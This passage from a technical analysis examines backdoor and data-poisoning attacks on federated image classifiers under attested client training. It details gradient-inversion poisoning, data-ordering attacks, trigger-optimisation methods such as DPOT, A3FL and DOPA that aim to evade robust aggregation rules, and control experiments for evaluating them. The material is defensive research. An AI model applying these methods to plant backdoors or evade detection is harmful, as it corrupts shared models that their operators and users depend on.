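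The proof first replaces the forged gradient with a forged local model, then replaces that model with data. If the forged gradient converges to $g$ and the target is $\theta^\dagger$, a local model fixed at $\theta^\dagger - g/(2\lambda)$ has the same effect on the global model as $g$. Instead of forging this local model, the attacker uses it to label many random inputs and submits them as training data. Honest training on this data recovers that model.

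For example, suppose the model has a single parameter, ten honest clients have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and the attacker wants the global model at 1. The global model settles at the average of the eleven local models, so the attacker needs a local model at 11. The attacker can't multiply its update by 11, but it can supply data whose best fit is 11.

Averaging still dilutes the attacker's influence, but the attacker can compensate with more extreme data or more data points. In linear regression, one invented data point is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of clients $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$. With inputs of ordinary size, the attacker needs on the order of $N^2$ points.

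Farhadkhani and colleagues tested a data poisoning attack on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Ten honest clients had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the model to classify every digit as the next one up. The attacker generated images to which its model gave roughly equal probabilities for all ten digits, rather than labelling random images, because these give the most information about where the boundaries between digits lie. The global model learned the shifted labels from 2,000 such images, despite the 60,000 honest ones.

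The figure of 2,000 makes the attack look easier than it is. Many of the images contained pixel values that no real image can have, and their labels were probabilities rather than single digits. Training also began close to the solution the attacker wanted. With valid pixel values, the attack needed about 100,000 images, even against only two honest clients.

The local loss in these proofs is a sum over examples, which also matters because a client gains influence by adding data. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue against using an average instead, because a client with a large dataset would then have no more influence than a client with a small one. Averaging would disadvantage an honest client with plenty of data, but it would also hinder an attacker who relies on training on many examples.

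The theorem has limits that matter for attested training. It describes where the global model ends up but not how soon, so it doesn't show that poisoned data can reproduce single-round model replacement. It also doesn't bound how much data the attacker may need. And it doesn't cover deep networks as a whole, partly because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so there is no single correct local model to recover from the data.

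The theory does apply when clients train only a network's last layer, as in the federated transfer learning of Section 4. Farhadkhani and colleagues successfully attacked the last layer of an image classifier this way, but they directly supplied the numbers that the layer takes as input. A real attacker would have to find images that produce those numbers.

#### A limit on every server rule

The same paper derives a bound on how well any aggregation rule can resist poisoned data. Suppose 48 clients have data that point to a parameter value of 0, and two have data that point to 1. The right answer is the average of the honest clients, which is 0 if those two are malicious, but 2/48, or about 0.042, if they are honest and two of the other 48 are malicious. The server receives the same data in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

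In general, with $F$ malicious clients out of $N$, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest clients. With two malicious clients out of 50, this factor is about 4.2%, slightly more than the 4% from the start of this section. Attestation can't lower the bound, because the malicious clients in the argument run the correct program on data that an honest client might have had.

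### Data that imitates gradients in deep networks

For deep networks, the evidence comes from experiments. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) borrowed a method from privacy attacks that reconstruct a client's images from its gradient. They computed a malicious gradient, then adjusted the pixels of invented images until they produced a similar gradient. They aimed to make the model useless, not to plant a backdoor.

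The attacker could read the model and had a separate sample of similar data, but couldn't see the honest examples in each batch. It made new poisoned images at every training step. The main experiments used a small convolutional network and CIFAR-10, with four runs for each setting.

Forged gradients reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of chance, even when they made up only 1% of each batch. Poisoned images designed to produce similar gradients were less reliable. The most effective images imitated "Little is Enough", a forged gradient that stays close enough to the honest average to look normal. At 1% poison, these images caused three of the four SGD runs to break down, using only valid pixel values. Images that imitated two cruder forgeries had little effect beyond slowing training slightly.

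With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, poisoned images never ruined the model, although forged gradients still did. At 20% poison, images that imitated gradient ascent cut the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 61.2%, and the model took 34 passes to reach its best accuracy instead of four. Adam acted on the combined gradient in that experiment, but a federated client may run it locally, before the server averages, so it may not give the same protection.

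Bouaziz and colleagues also tested the MultiKrum rule from Section 4. At 1% poison, it accepted 92% of the images that imitated "Little is Enough" and none of those that imitated gradient ascent. At 5% poison, the accepted images lowered accuracy drastically.

Poisoned data gives an attacker less control over the update than a forged gradient does, because an image has far fewer numbers to adjust. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, while an update to ResNet-18 has 11.2 million. An attacker would need about 3,600 images to match that number, and even then couldn't produce every possible update. The attack also became weaker as Bouaziz and colleagues restricted the images, first to valid pixel values and then to small changes to real photographs.

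Translating these results to attested training takes some care. If each client takes only one step per round on the same number of examples, two clients out of 50 with nothing but poisoned images correspond to 4% poison. If a client takes 40 steps, its owner must choose all the images before the first one. The search then has to follow the effect of every pixel through the whole run:

$$\min_{D'} \ \|F(w_t, D') - \Delta^*\|$$

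Here $\Delta^*$ is the forged update the attacker wants to send. An owner who can read the model can run this search outside the enclave, but the computation grows with the number of steps. If the owner doesn't know how the data will be shuffled, the images also have to work in almost any order.

A backdoor attacker may not need inversion, because triggered images with the target label already produce a gradient towards the backdoor. Inversion could still help to disguise the images. Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, changed a small fraction of the training images almost imperceptibly and kept their correct labels, so that their gradients pointed in the same direction as a malicious example's. The trained network then misclassified one chosen test image. This attack is narrower than a backdoor, but it shows that matching gradients can cause a specific error in a deep network.

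Inversion is much less promising as a substitute for scaling. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the network's output is $p - y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. Its length can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, however wrong the prediction is. The gradient for the parameters also depends on the values inside the network, so some images produce larger gradients than others, but no label can make an image's gradient 25 times as large as that of an example the model already gets completely wrong.

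### Choosing the order of the data

An attacker may be able to steer training without inventing any images. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, left the images and labels alone and changed only how training used them. To see why the order matters, let $L_j$ be the loss on batch $j$. After $K$ steps of SGD from $w_1$, the model is

$$w_{K+1} = w_1 - \eta \sum_{j} \nabla L_j(w_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(w_1)\,\nabla L_k(w_1) + \dots$$

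Reordering the batches changes the double sum but not the first sum, because the double sum accounts for how earlier batches alter the effect of later ones. If a client takes a single step on all its data, there is no batch order for an attacker to exploit.

Reordering training data can have a large effect over many steps. ResNet-18 normally reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32. When Shumailov and colleagues sorted the batches by loss without changing their contents, the best accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When they sorted individual images, which changed which images shared a batch, accuracy fell to about chance soon after the attack began.

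To plant a backdoor, the attacker could also repeat some images and leave out others. The attacker worked out the gradient that a batch of triggered images would produce, drew 300 random batches of ordinary images, and used the one whose gradient was closest. Although the network never trained on the trigger, the ASR reached 91% with a flag-like pattern spread over the whole image, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary poisoned data and 11% for no attack. An attacker who couldn't read the model reached 68%. The results varied a lot between target classes, and a trigger made of nine white lines reached only 34% at best.

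In these experiments, the attacker supplied the batches for the only model being trained. In federated learning, averaging would dilute the effect as it does any other malicious update, so the 91% isn't an estimate for one client among 50. Ordering the data also adds little for an owner who can load mislabelled images. It becomes more useful when somebody checks the data, because every image is real and correctly labelled.

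The enclave therefore has to control the order, and the exact requirement follows from writing the order into the formula for an honest update:

$$\Delta_k = F(w_t, D_k, \pi)$$

Attestation fixes $F$ but not the order $\pi$, so the program has to draw $\pi$ inside the enclave after the dataset is final, for example with the secret per-round seed from Section 2. Shumailov and colleagues similarly want developers to show the source of the randomness that selects their batches.

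A random order isn't enough if the host can interfere with what the enclave reads. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system and the disk among the places where an ordering attack could be carried out, and on a malicious client the attacker controls both. An enclave with too little memory for the whole dataset has to fetch images during training, and the host could return a different image from the one requested. The program must therefore check each image against a fingerprint it took beforehand, and use every image exactly once per pass.

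These measures stop an owner from controlling the order of the images, but not from choosing which ordinary images to load. An owner who finds a set whose gradients resemble those of a triggered batch can load only those images, and shuffling them will have little effect. Preventing this requires controlling what the dataset contains.

### How much power attestation removes

If the server has no defences, training inside trusted execution environments greatly reduces the attacker's power. Two malicious clients out of 50 could otherwise move the global model as far as they like, but with this restriction they contribute only 4% of the average.

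A limit on the length of updates makes the loss much smaller, because it restricts forged updates too. By the bound in Section 3, a maximum length $C$ holds clients with a combined share $\alpha$ to $\alpha C$ per round, whether they forge or not. Compared with a poisoned update $\Delta_D$, forging can then increase the length by a factor of at most

$$\max\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_D\|}\right)$$

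If poisoned training already produces updates of length $C$, scaling them up doesn't help the attacker. This may well happen late in training, when honest clients' images produce small gradients and freshly mislabelled ones produce large ones. The analysis in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) similarly suggests that, in attacks that aim to ruin the whole model, poisoned gradients are much longer than clean ones and point the opposite way. A backdoor attacker usually mixes in clean images, which should make the difference smaller.

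Forging updates still gives an attacker more control over their direction than poisoning data does. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies backdoors by $\delta$, the expected distance between malicious and honest updates. Server rules that discard or shrink outliers work well when $\delta$ is large but let small deviations through. Fenaux and colleagues broke 13 defences by adjusting malicious updates to what each defence allowed, using at most four malicious clients out of 20 and sometimes only one. Their attacker knew every honest update and could change its own directly. An attacker using an attested client can adjust $\delta$ only through that client's data, for example by lowering the poison rate, and has to guess what the other clients will send.

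The table compares the two kinds of attacker for the example in which two of 50 clients are malicious. Each entry is the furthest the attacker can push the global model in one round, measured in ordinary update lengths. The figures hold if a poisoned update is as long as an honest one from a client with the same amount of data.

| Server rule | Forged updates | Poisoned data, normal amount | Poisoned data, ten times the normal amount |
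|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no length limit | No upper limit (1 with 25-fold scaling) | 0.04 | 0.04, or at most 0.4 with longer training |
| Equal weights, limit of one ordinary length | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weights by example count, no length limit | No upper limit | 0.04 | 0.29, or at most 2.9 with longer training |
| Weights by example count, limit of one ordinary length | Almost 1, with a false count | 0.04 | 0.29 |

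If the server weights all clients equally and tightly limits the length of each update, attestation doesn't reduce how far an attacker can move the shared model, though it does remove some of the attacker's control over the direction. If the server weights clients by their number of training examples, attestation prevents false counts. An attacker with enough storage and computing time can still regain much of the lost weight by training on more examples, unless the program caps the count.

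Attestation is therefore most useful where the server can't limit the length of individual updates, as under secure aggregation. A measured training program can shorten the update inside the client's enclave before masking it, and the server can then use the attestation report to confirm that the program applied the limit.

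## Triggers re-optimised against each round's global model

Suppose a malicious client puts the same yellow square on the stop signs in its training photographs every round. At the start of a round, the global model may still classify most of those signs correctly, because honest clients' updates have diluted the malicious client's earlier ones. The malicious client labels the signs "speed limit", so local training has to change the model a lot to fit those labels. Honest clients' training doesn't make those changes, so the malicious update points away from theirs, and late in training it may also be much larger. A server that compares updates could detect this in any round when the client has to reinforce the backdoor.

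In terms of gradients, a malicious client with poison rate $p$ begins its training in the direction given by

$$g_{\text{mal}} = (1-p)\,g_{\text{clean}} + p\,g_{\text{bd}}$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the average gradient on its clean images and $g_{\text{bd}}$ the average gradient on its triggered images with the target label. The attacker could hide by lowering $p$, but this weakens the backdoor. DPOT, the attack in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*, tries to make $g_{\text{bd}}$ small instead. It looks for a trigger that the current global model already tends to read as the target class. Training on that trigger changes little, because there is little error to correct.

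### How DPOT chooses a trigger

Let the mask $M$ mark the pixels that the trigger covers, and let $\delta$ hold their new values. The triggered version of an image $x$ is

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot\delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With $\tau$ for the target label, as in Section 1, DPOT solves

$$\min_{M,\,\delta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} L\big(f_{w_t}(x'),\,\tau\big)$$

with a limit on the number of pixels in $M$. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's parameters until the loss is low. DPOT holds the global model $w_t$ fixed and adjusts the data.

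A pixel is either in the trigger or not, so the attacker can't find the positions by small adjustments. DPOT uses the gradient to calculate how strongly the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel's value, adds this up over the attacker's images, and keeps the pixels with the largest totals. A pixel that matters in only one image gets a low total. The method is approximate because the trigger may change a pixel's value by much more than a slight amount. The chosen pixels don't have to touch, so the trigger may look like scattered dots rather than a sticker.

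After choosing the trigger's pixel positions, DPOT sets their values by gradient descent. The malicious client then adds the trigger to half of its local images and relabels them. Training on the other half, which stays clean, teaches the model the main task and makes part of the update look like an honest client's.

The attacker repeats the search each time a new global model arrives, because averaging changes which pixels the model responds to. The best trigger in round 50 may not be the best in round 60, so at test time the attacker needs a trigger that suits the model in use.

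DPOT passes the test in Section 4 because it changes only the data. But the attacker must read each global model and change the data between rounds, and Section 8 considers how to prevent this. Random cropping inside the enclave could also weaken DPOT in particular, because it moves the trigger's pixels away from the positions the attacker chose them for.

### The concealment argument with two parameters

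Zhang, Gong and Reiter justify the attack with a linear model, which is simple enough to check by hand. Take a model with weights $w = (0.5, 0.25)$ and an input $x = (1, 2)$. The prediction is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1$, and the true value is 1.2. With squared error as the loss, the honest gradient is

$$2(1 - 1.2)\,(1,2) = (-0.4,\,-0.8)$$

The attacker wants the model to output 3 on triggered inputs, can change only the second entry of the input, and gives poisoned data half the weight in the training loss.

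A fixed trigger might set the second entry to 0. The model then predicts 0.5 for the triggered input $(1, 0)$, which is 2.5 too low, and the backdoor gradient is $(-5, 0)$. Averaging this with the honest gradient gives $(-2.7, -0.4)$. This mixture is about three times as long as the honest gradient, and their cosine similarity is 0.57, where 1 would mean the same direction.

An optimised trigger sets the second entry to 10. The model already predicts $0.5 + 2.5 = 3$ for $(1, 10)$, so the backdoor loss and its gradient are both zero. The mixed gradient is $(-0.2, -0.4)$, which is half as long as the honest gradient because half of the data contributes nothing. The two gradients have a cosine of 1, so a server that compares only directions would see no difference.

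Between these two cases, the argument is less tidy. The table adds a trigger that comes close to the target without reaching it.

| Second entry | Prediction | Backdoor loss | Length of backdoor gradient | Cosine with honest gradient | Length of mixed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 5.00 | 0.57 | 2.73 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 8.06 | 0.95 | 4.46 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

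Moving the entry from 0 to 8 removes 96% of the backdoor loss, but the backdoor gradient gets longer because it is twice the error multiplied by the input, and the input has grown faster than the error has shrunk. The mixed gradient is now five times as long as the honest one, whose length is 0.89. Its direction looks much better, but a server that checks length would spot this client more easily than the one with the fixed trigger.

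### What the update still teaches

With the second entry at 10, the poisoned half of the data has no effect on the update's direction, so an honest client with the same clean example would push the global model the same way. The attack still succeeds in the sense that the global model outputs 3 on $(1, 10)$, but it already did so before the malicious client trained, which means the attacker has found an existing mistake in the model rather than planted one.

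This is a general problem for the concealment argument. Suppose the malicious clients have a share $\alpha$ of the average and each takes one training step with learning rate $\eta$. To a first approximation, their poisoned images change the global model's backdoor loss by

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \approx -\,\alpha\,\eta\,p\,\|g_{\text{bd}}\|^2$$

A trigger that hides the update by shrinking the backdoor gradient to a tenth of its length also reduces to a hundredth what the model learns from the poisoned images in that step.

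Actual training departs from the perfect case, though, so poisoned data may still help the attacker. The attacker optimises the trigger for $w_t$, but honest updates move the global model to $w_{t+1}$, where the trigger may work less well. The malicious client's own model also shifts as it trains on the clean half of its data. If it starts to classify triggered images correctly, the poisoned half produces a gradient that pushes it back towards misclassifying them. Poisoned training could therefore preserve a mistake that honest training would have removed, and could strengthen that mistake over many rounds.

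Zhang, Gong and Reiter used their optimised triggers on a system in which every client was honest, to test how much of DPOT's success comes from the training and how much from the trigger. Section 7 gives the results.

### What the proposition covers

The formal claim is that optimising the trigger brings the malicious update closer to the honest one. For the linear model, the proof shows that the optimisation minimises an upper bound on the backdoor gradient, not the gradient itself. If inputs can't be longer than $R$, the bound in the example above is

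$$\|g_{\text{bd}}\| \le 2R\,|\text{error}|$$

Changing the second entry from 0 to 8 cuts this bound by 80% but increases the real gradient by 61%. The bound forces the gradient to shrink only when the error is close to zero.

This part of the argument does carry over to deep networks. As Section 5 explained, the gradient at the output of a classifier is $p - y$, the predicted probabilities minus the label. If the model gives a triggered image the target label with probability $q$, the length of that vector is at most $\sqrt{2}(1-q)$, so

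$$\|g_{\text{bd}}\| \le \sqrt{2}\,\|J\|\,(1-q)$$

where $J$ describes how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters for that image. At $q$ = 99%, the output error is at most 0.014, and the gradient is likely to be small. At $q$ = 60% it may not be, because changing the trigger also changes $J$, just as changing the second entry changed the length of the input.

The linear proof doesn't show that a suitable trigger exists for a given network. In the example, the attacker could set the entry to 10 because nothing limited it. If the largest permitted value were 5, the prediction would stop at 1.75 and the backdoor loss couldn't reach zero. Real pixels have such limits, and the attacker can change only a few of them. The proof also covers only one gradient, not the many steps of local training. For deep networks, the argument gives a plausible reason why DPOT might evade detection,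 but only experiments can show whether it does.

### A3FL and a model that unlearns the trigger

An older attack, *A3FL* (2023), also optimises its trigger on the global model but addresses a different problem. Zhang, Jia and colleagues observed that triggers optimised on a malicious client's own model often work there but fail on the global model after averaging. The attacker can't predict what the other clients will send, so A3FL optimises the trigger to work even if the server knows exactly what it is and trains the global model to ignore it.

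The attacker makes a second copy of the global model, $w_t'$, and trains it to give triggered images their correct labels. The trigger then has to fool both models:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_{w_t}(x'),\tau) + \lambda\,L(f_{w_t'}(x'),\tau)\big], \qquad w_t' = \arg\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_w(x'),\,y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the model that is unlearning the trigger. The attacker adjusts the trigger several times, lets $w_t'$ take one step towards unlearning it, and then repeats the cycle. In practice $w_t'$ never completes the minimisation. Zhang, Jia and colleagues warn that if it unlearned the trigger fully, the search would have difficulty finding a trigger that fools even the ordinary global model, so they reduce $\lambda$ as $w_t'$ diverges from the global model.

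A3FL changes only the trigger's values. The trigger's shape and position stay fixed, by default as a 5 × 5 square in the top left corner. If $\lambda$ is zero, A3FL's objective is the same as DPOT's with the mask fixed in advance.

The extra term seems to help the backdoor last rather than help plant it. In a test under FedAvg with 20 malicious clients out of 100, the ASR at the end of the attack was 100% with or without the term. After 500 rounds of honest training, it was 97.7% with the term and 93.4% without, and after 1,000 rounds it was 84.7% with and 69.0% without. One client in five is a large share for an attacker to control, so the test gives little evidence of how much the term matters for a single malicious client.

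*A3FL*'s threat model allows the attacker to manipulate updates, but the attack doesn't do so. Each malicious client poisoned 25% of its data and trained with the same settings as honest clients. Malicious clients picked for the same round shared one trigger, which they can also do by putting the same trigger in their data. The whole attack therefore still works under attested training.

One observation by Zhang, Jia and colleagues counts against the idea that optimised triggers conceal updates. They recorded how often Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to the others, picked a malicious client. Krum picked clients with optimised triggers only twice, less often than it picked clients with fixed triggers. The case study was small, and several of its attacks also altered the training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger. But it suggests that a low backdoor loss on the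 global model doesn't necessarily make an update resemble the others.

### DOPA and the single client

DPOT's clients take part in every round. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for a single malicious client among 100, in a system where the server picks ten clients per round. Over a 50-round attack, the server should pick the malicious client only about five times, so the attacker needs a trigger that keeps working as the global model changes.

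DOPA's answer is to simulate other clients. The attacker makes several copies of the global model (three by default) and trains each on a different part of the local data with a different learning rate. The copies drift apart, roughly as honest clients' models do. The attacker then looks for one trigger that fools all of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{f_k}\big[L(f_k(x'),\,\tau)\big]$$

At each step, every copy $f_k$ gives a gradient $g_k$ that describes how to improve the trigger for that copy. DOPA combines these gradients, with more weight for copies that the trigger already fools, and measures how far they agree:

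$$C = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_j)\big)$$

$C$ is 1 if all $K$ gradients point the same way and 0 if none of them agree. The search takes larger steps when $C$ is high, on the reasoning that a change that works on every copy will probably work on the real global model too. Before this search, a separate part called FedFusion moves the average, spread and overall size of the trigger's pixel values towards chosen targets.

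Under FedAvg on CIFAR-10, with one malicious client and fairly similar data across clients, DOPA reached an ASR of 100% and A3FL reached 99.2%. When most clients had images from only a few classes, DOPA still reached 99.99%, but A3FL fell to 17.0%. This fits the explanation that a trigger optimised on one client's unusual data, against one model, doesn't transfer well. On TinyImageNet, a harder task with 200 classes, DOPA reached 78.0% and A3FL reached 58.2%.

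However, Qin and colleagues ran all of their attacks with the same random seed, and chance matters a great deal to an attacker who depends on being selected by the server. In about one run in nine, the server would pick a given client no more than twice in 50 rounds. The published figures don't show how DOPA performs when the attacker is selected so rarely.

The paper calls the attacker "black-box", but the attacker copies the global model and trains the copies, which requires white-box access (Section 2). The paper also gives the attacker control of the client's training and updates, though the attack as described hardly uses it. Once the trigger is ready, the client trains on the poisoned images for a few passes, five in the paper's example, and sends the result. An enclave would fix the number of passes, although the client could imitate extra ones by copying images (Section 5). FedFusion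 changes only the trigger and needs control only of the data.

### Newer attacks that combine triggers with forbidden steps

Other attack designers also object that an optimised trigger may not be a real backdoor. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* argues that a trigger which merely pushes images across the model's decision boundaries may not create an independent backdoor that can resist dilution. Its attack, EDBA, looks for a trigger that changes the model's output for an image as much as possible, regardless of the target label. Local training then has to connect the trigger to that label.

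This gives training a larger role, but it may not avoid the problem, since EDBA also finds its trigger by searching for inputs that disturb an existing model. EDBA also has to change more than the data. It penalises distance from the global model during training, and on CIFAR-10 its malicious clients used five times the honest clients' learning rate for two passes instead of twelve.

*Coupled Trigger Optimization and Vulnerable Parameter Alignment for Persistent Backdoor Attacks* (2026) likewise pairs an optimised trigger with a restriction on the update's direction. A client training inside an enclave could use the trigger but couldn't impose the restriction.

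| Attack | What the search changes | What the trigger has to fool or disturb | What the attack needs besides data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOT | Positions and values of pixels | The current global model | Nothing |
| A3FL | Values at a fixed position | The global model and a copy that is unlearning the trigger | Nothing |
| DOPA | Values at a fixed position | Several copies trained in different ways | Nothing, unless honest clients make a different number of passes |
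| EDBA (images) | Pixel values | The current global model, without a target label | A penalty in the loss, different training settings |

### Backdoor or adversarial patch

An attacker can make an honestly trained image classifier fail by adding a computed pattern to its input. A pattern that works on many different images is called a universal adversarial pattern, or an adversarial patch if it covers only a small area. Neither requires any influence over training, whereas a backdoor has to be trained into the model.

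An attack that optimises its trigger on the global model may plant a backdoor, exploit a weakness the model already has, or do some of both. The ASR can't distinguish these cases because it only measures the share of triggered images classified as the target class. Durability can't distinguish them either, because a trigger that still works 1,000 rounds after the attack may rely on a lasting backdoor or on a weakness that honest training never repairs.

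Qin and colleagues found direct evidence of this by accident. In some runs, the server rejected every update from the malicious client, but DOPA's trigger still had an ASR of 40% to 50% on the final global model. They then trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with no malicious clients and tested a saved trigger on it. The model classified 92.2% of clean images correctly, so ordinary mistakes should have put only about 1% of images from other classes in the target class. With the trigger, the ASR was 50.4%. They concluded that the trigger behaves "more like a universal adversarial pattern" than an implant made for one model.

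Since 50.4% is just over the threshold in Section 2, this result would count as a successful backdoor attack even though nobody attacked the model. Poisoned training probably accounts for much of the gap between 50.4% and the 100% ASR that DOPA reached under FedAvg in the same kind of setting. The trigger's effect also depends on the task. On TinyImageNet, DOPA's ASR stayed low when the server rejected the malicious updates, which suggests that the trigger had little effect on its own there.

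Backdoors need different defences from patches that work on an honestly trained model. Rejecting suspicious updates, or preventing clients from changing their data, can stop a backdoor from forming, but neither stops such a patch. Anyone who can read the finished model can look for one, even if they took no part in the training. To defend against patches, the operator would have to make the model more robust, check its inputs, or keep attackers from reading it.

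An assessor who tests any of these attacks should therefore run a control by training the system with only honest clients, searching for a trigger on its global models with the same method and pixel limit, and measuring the ASR. If the attack reaches 95% and the control 10%, malicious clients are the main danger and better control of their updates is worthwhile. If the attack reaches 95% but the control reaches 90%, even a perfect defence against poisoning would leave nearly all of the risk.

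## Testing server-side defences against data-only backdoors

Robust aggregation replaces FedAvg's plain average with a rule that discards, shrinks or outvotes updates that differ from the rest. Researchers designed many of these rules against attackers who could send arbitrary updates. Under attested training, every update comes from the agreed program, so a malicious update may not differ much from an honest one. Tests of these rules also need the control from Section 6, because an optimised trigger can work on a model that nobody poisoned.

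### How the rules work

The median rule sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and uses the middle one, so an enormous value has no more effect than a slightly high one.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

Krum compares whole updates by adding up the distances from each one to its *n* − *m* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of clients and *m* is the number the server assumes are malicious. In each round, the server uses only the update with the lowest total.

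Robust federated aggregation (RFA) uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) explains that RFA finds this point by repeatedly recalculating a weighted average. Moving an update farther from the median in the same direction does not increase its influence on the result.

FoolsGold compares the directions of clients' updates and gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar. This assumes that malicious clients share a goal while honest clients have different data.

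FLAME groups clients by the direction of their updates and drops those outside the main group. It then shortens any remaining update longer than the median length and adds random noise to the result.

FLAIR compares each update with the direction of the global model's last movement. It scores the update by how strongly it reverses that movement, parameter by parameter, and over many rounds it lowers the weight of clients with unusual scores.

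FLCert divides the clients into groups, trains a separate global model for each group, and has the models vote on every prediction. With five groups, two malicious clients can corrupt at most two models, and the other three can outvote them.

Most of these rules require comparing individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. FLCert is an exception, because the server needs only one sum per group. Limiting the length of updates can also work with secure aggregation. The client's enclave can enforce the limit (Section 5), or, as Fenaux and colleagues note, the client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is short enough without revealing it.

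A small example shows where the rules help. Four honest clients send 1, 2, 2.8 and 4 for a single parameter, which average 2.45. A fifth, malicious client sends either 50 or 4.2.

| Malicious value | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.96 | 2.8 | 2.93 | 2 |
| 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.93 | 4 |

(With one parameter, RFA gives the same result as the median.)

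Every robust rule does far better than averaging when the attacker sends 50, but none does when the attacker sends 4.2. Krum does worst in the second case because the malicious value is close to the honest client's value of 4, so Krum selects 4.

### What honest computation hides

Attested training removes several signs of forged updates. No client can multiply its update by 25, send the difference between a prepared model and the current one, or zero out the changes to selected parameters. An attacker can still lengthen its update by copying images (Section 5), but the length limit in a rule like FLAME applies to that update too.

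Server-side defences can still look for the effect of wrong labels on an update's direction and length (Section 6). Malicious clients with the same trigger may also send similar updates, though this doesn't help when there is only one malicious client. An attacker could load one poisoned dataset onto all its clients to make their updates reinforce each other (Section 4), but this would also make the clients easier for FoolsGold to find.

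Honest clients with unusual data can produce the same signals as attackers. In *FL-CLEANER*, Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) describe this problem in FedCAM, their earlier defence, which gives each client an error score. When clients' data differed, the honest clients with the most distinctive data often scored about as badly as attackers. FedCAM also removed around half of the participants in each round, which slows learning when each client has different data to contribute.

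A calculation shows how little the median does against small deviations. Suppose 48 honest clients' values for one parameter follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and two malicious clients both send values above the middle. The median moves up by about one place among the honest values, while the average moves in proportion to the distance *d* between the malicious values and the honest average:

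$$\text{shift of the median} \approx \frac{1}{48} \times \frac{\sigma}{0.4} \approx 0.052\,\sigma, \qquad \text{shift of the average} = \frac{2}{50}\,d = 0.04\,d$$

The 0.4 is the height of the bell curve at its centre when $\sigma$ is 1. The attacker shifts the median and the average equally when *d* = 1.3$\sigma$. When *d* is smaller, the median shifts further, so replacing FedAvg with the median would slightly increase the attacker's effect on that parameter.

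Shifts of only 0.05$\sigma$ can add up when they occur in the attacker's chosen direction in every parameter at once and recur in the next round. Fenaux and colleagues describe this build-up for median-of-means, a related rule that averages client updates in random groups and then takes the median of those averages. Their attacker forged updates. An attacker limited to data has less control over the direction of each parameter's shift, but doesn't need large deviations either.

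### The DPOT results

Zhang, Gong and Reiter tested DPOT against robust aggregation rules in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*. The figures here come from the first version, published in May 2024, and are worth checking against the second, from September 2024.

The experiments used four image datasets and 50 or 100 clients. The nominal share of malicious clients was 5%, but in the 50-client runs two clients were malicious, or 4%. Malicious clients poisoned half of their local data, and every client took part in every round.

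On CIFAR-10, DPOT's final attack success rate (ASR) was 100% under FedAvg, the median and RFA. The table compares DPOT with a fixed trigger.

| Trigger | FedAvg | FLAIR | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOT's, optimised each round | 100% | 62.3% | 59.8% |
| Fixed | 100% | 15% | 19% |

With no defence, optimising the trigger did not change the final result. Two clients who pasted the same pattern onto their images in every round also reached 100%, although they supplied only 4% of the average. This agrees with the sketch in Section 5, where a small share can plant a strong backdoor if honest training is slow to erase it.

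The optimised trigger did much better against FLAIR and FLAME, and both results are above the 50% that Zhang, Gong and Reiter count as success. The control experiment described below considerably changes the interpretation of this comparison, which on its own suggests that the defences stop fixed triggers but fail against DPOT.

#### The comparison with A3FL

In the same paper, A3FL's trigger reached only 48.9% under FedAvg, which is hard to reconcile with the results of about 99% in Sections 4 and 6, each with one malicious client among 100. The trigger also did worse under FedAvg than a fixed one, despite being optimised, which suggests a problem with the settings or the implementation.

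Uneven data could be the cause, since it also weakened A3FL in Qin and colleagues' tests. Either way, the 48.9% isn't a reliable measure of A3FL's normal strength, or a good reason to leave A3FL out of a test.

#### Trigger size and malicious ratio

DPOT's ASR against FLAIR rose from 27% with a 9-pixel trigger to 99% with a 100-pixel trigger. Those triggers cover about 1% and 10% of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels. Whether FLAIR stops DPOT therefore depends on how large a pattern the attacker can put on an input without anyone noticing. The threat model should include that limit, based on the application. A sticker can cover a tenth of a road sign, but a similar pattern on a passport photograph would probably attract attention.

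More pixels also make a stronger adversarial patch, which works without poisoned training, so the rise from 27% to 99% doesn't by itself show that FLAIR let more poison through. To find out whether it did, the experimenter has to repeat the control at each patch size.

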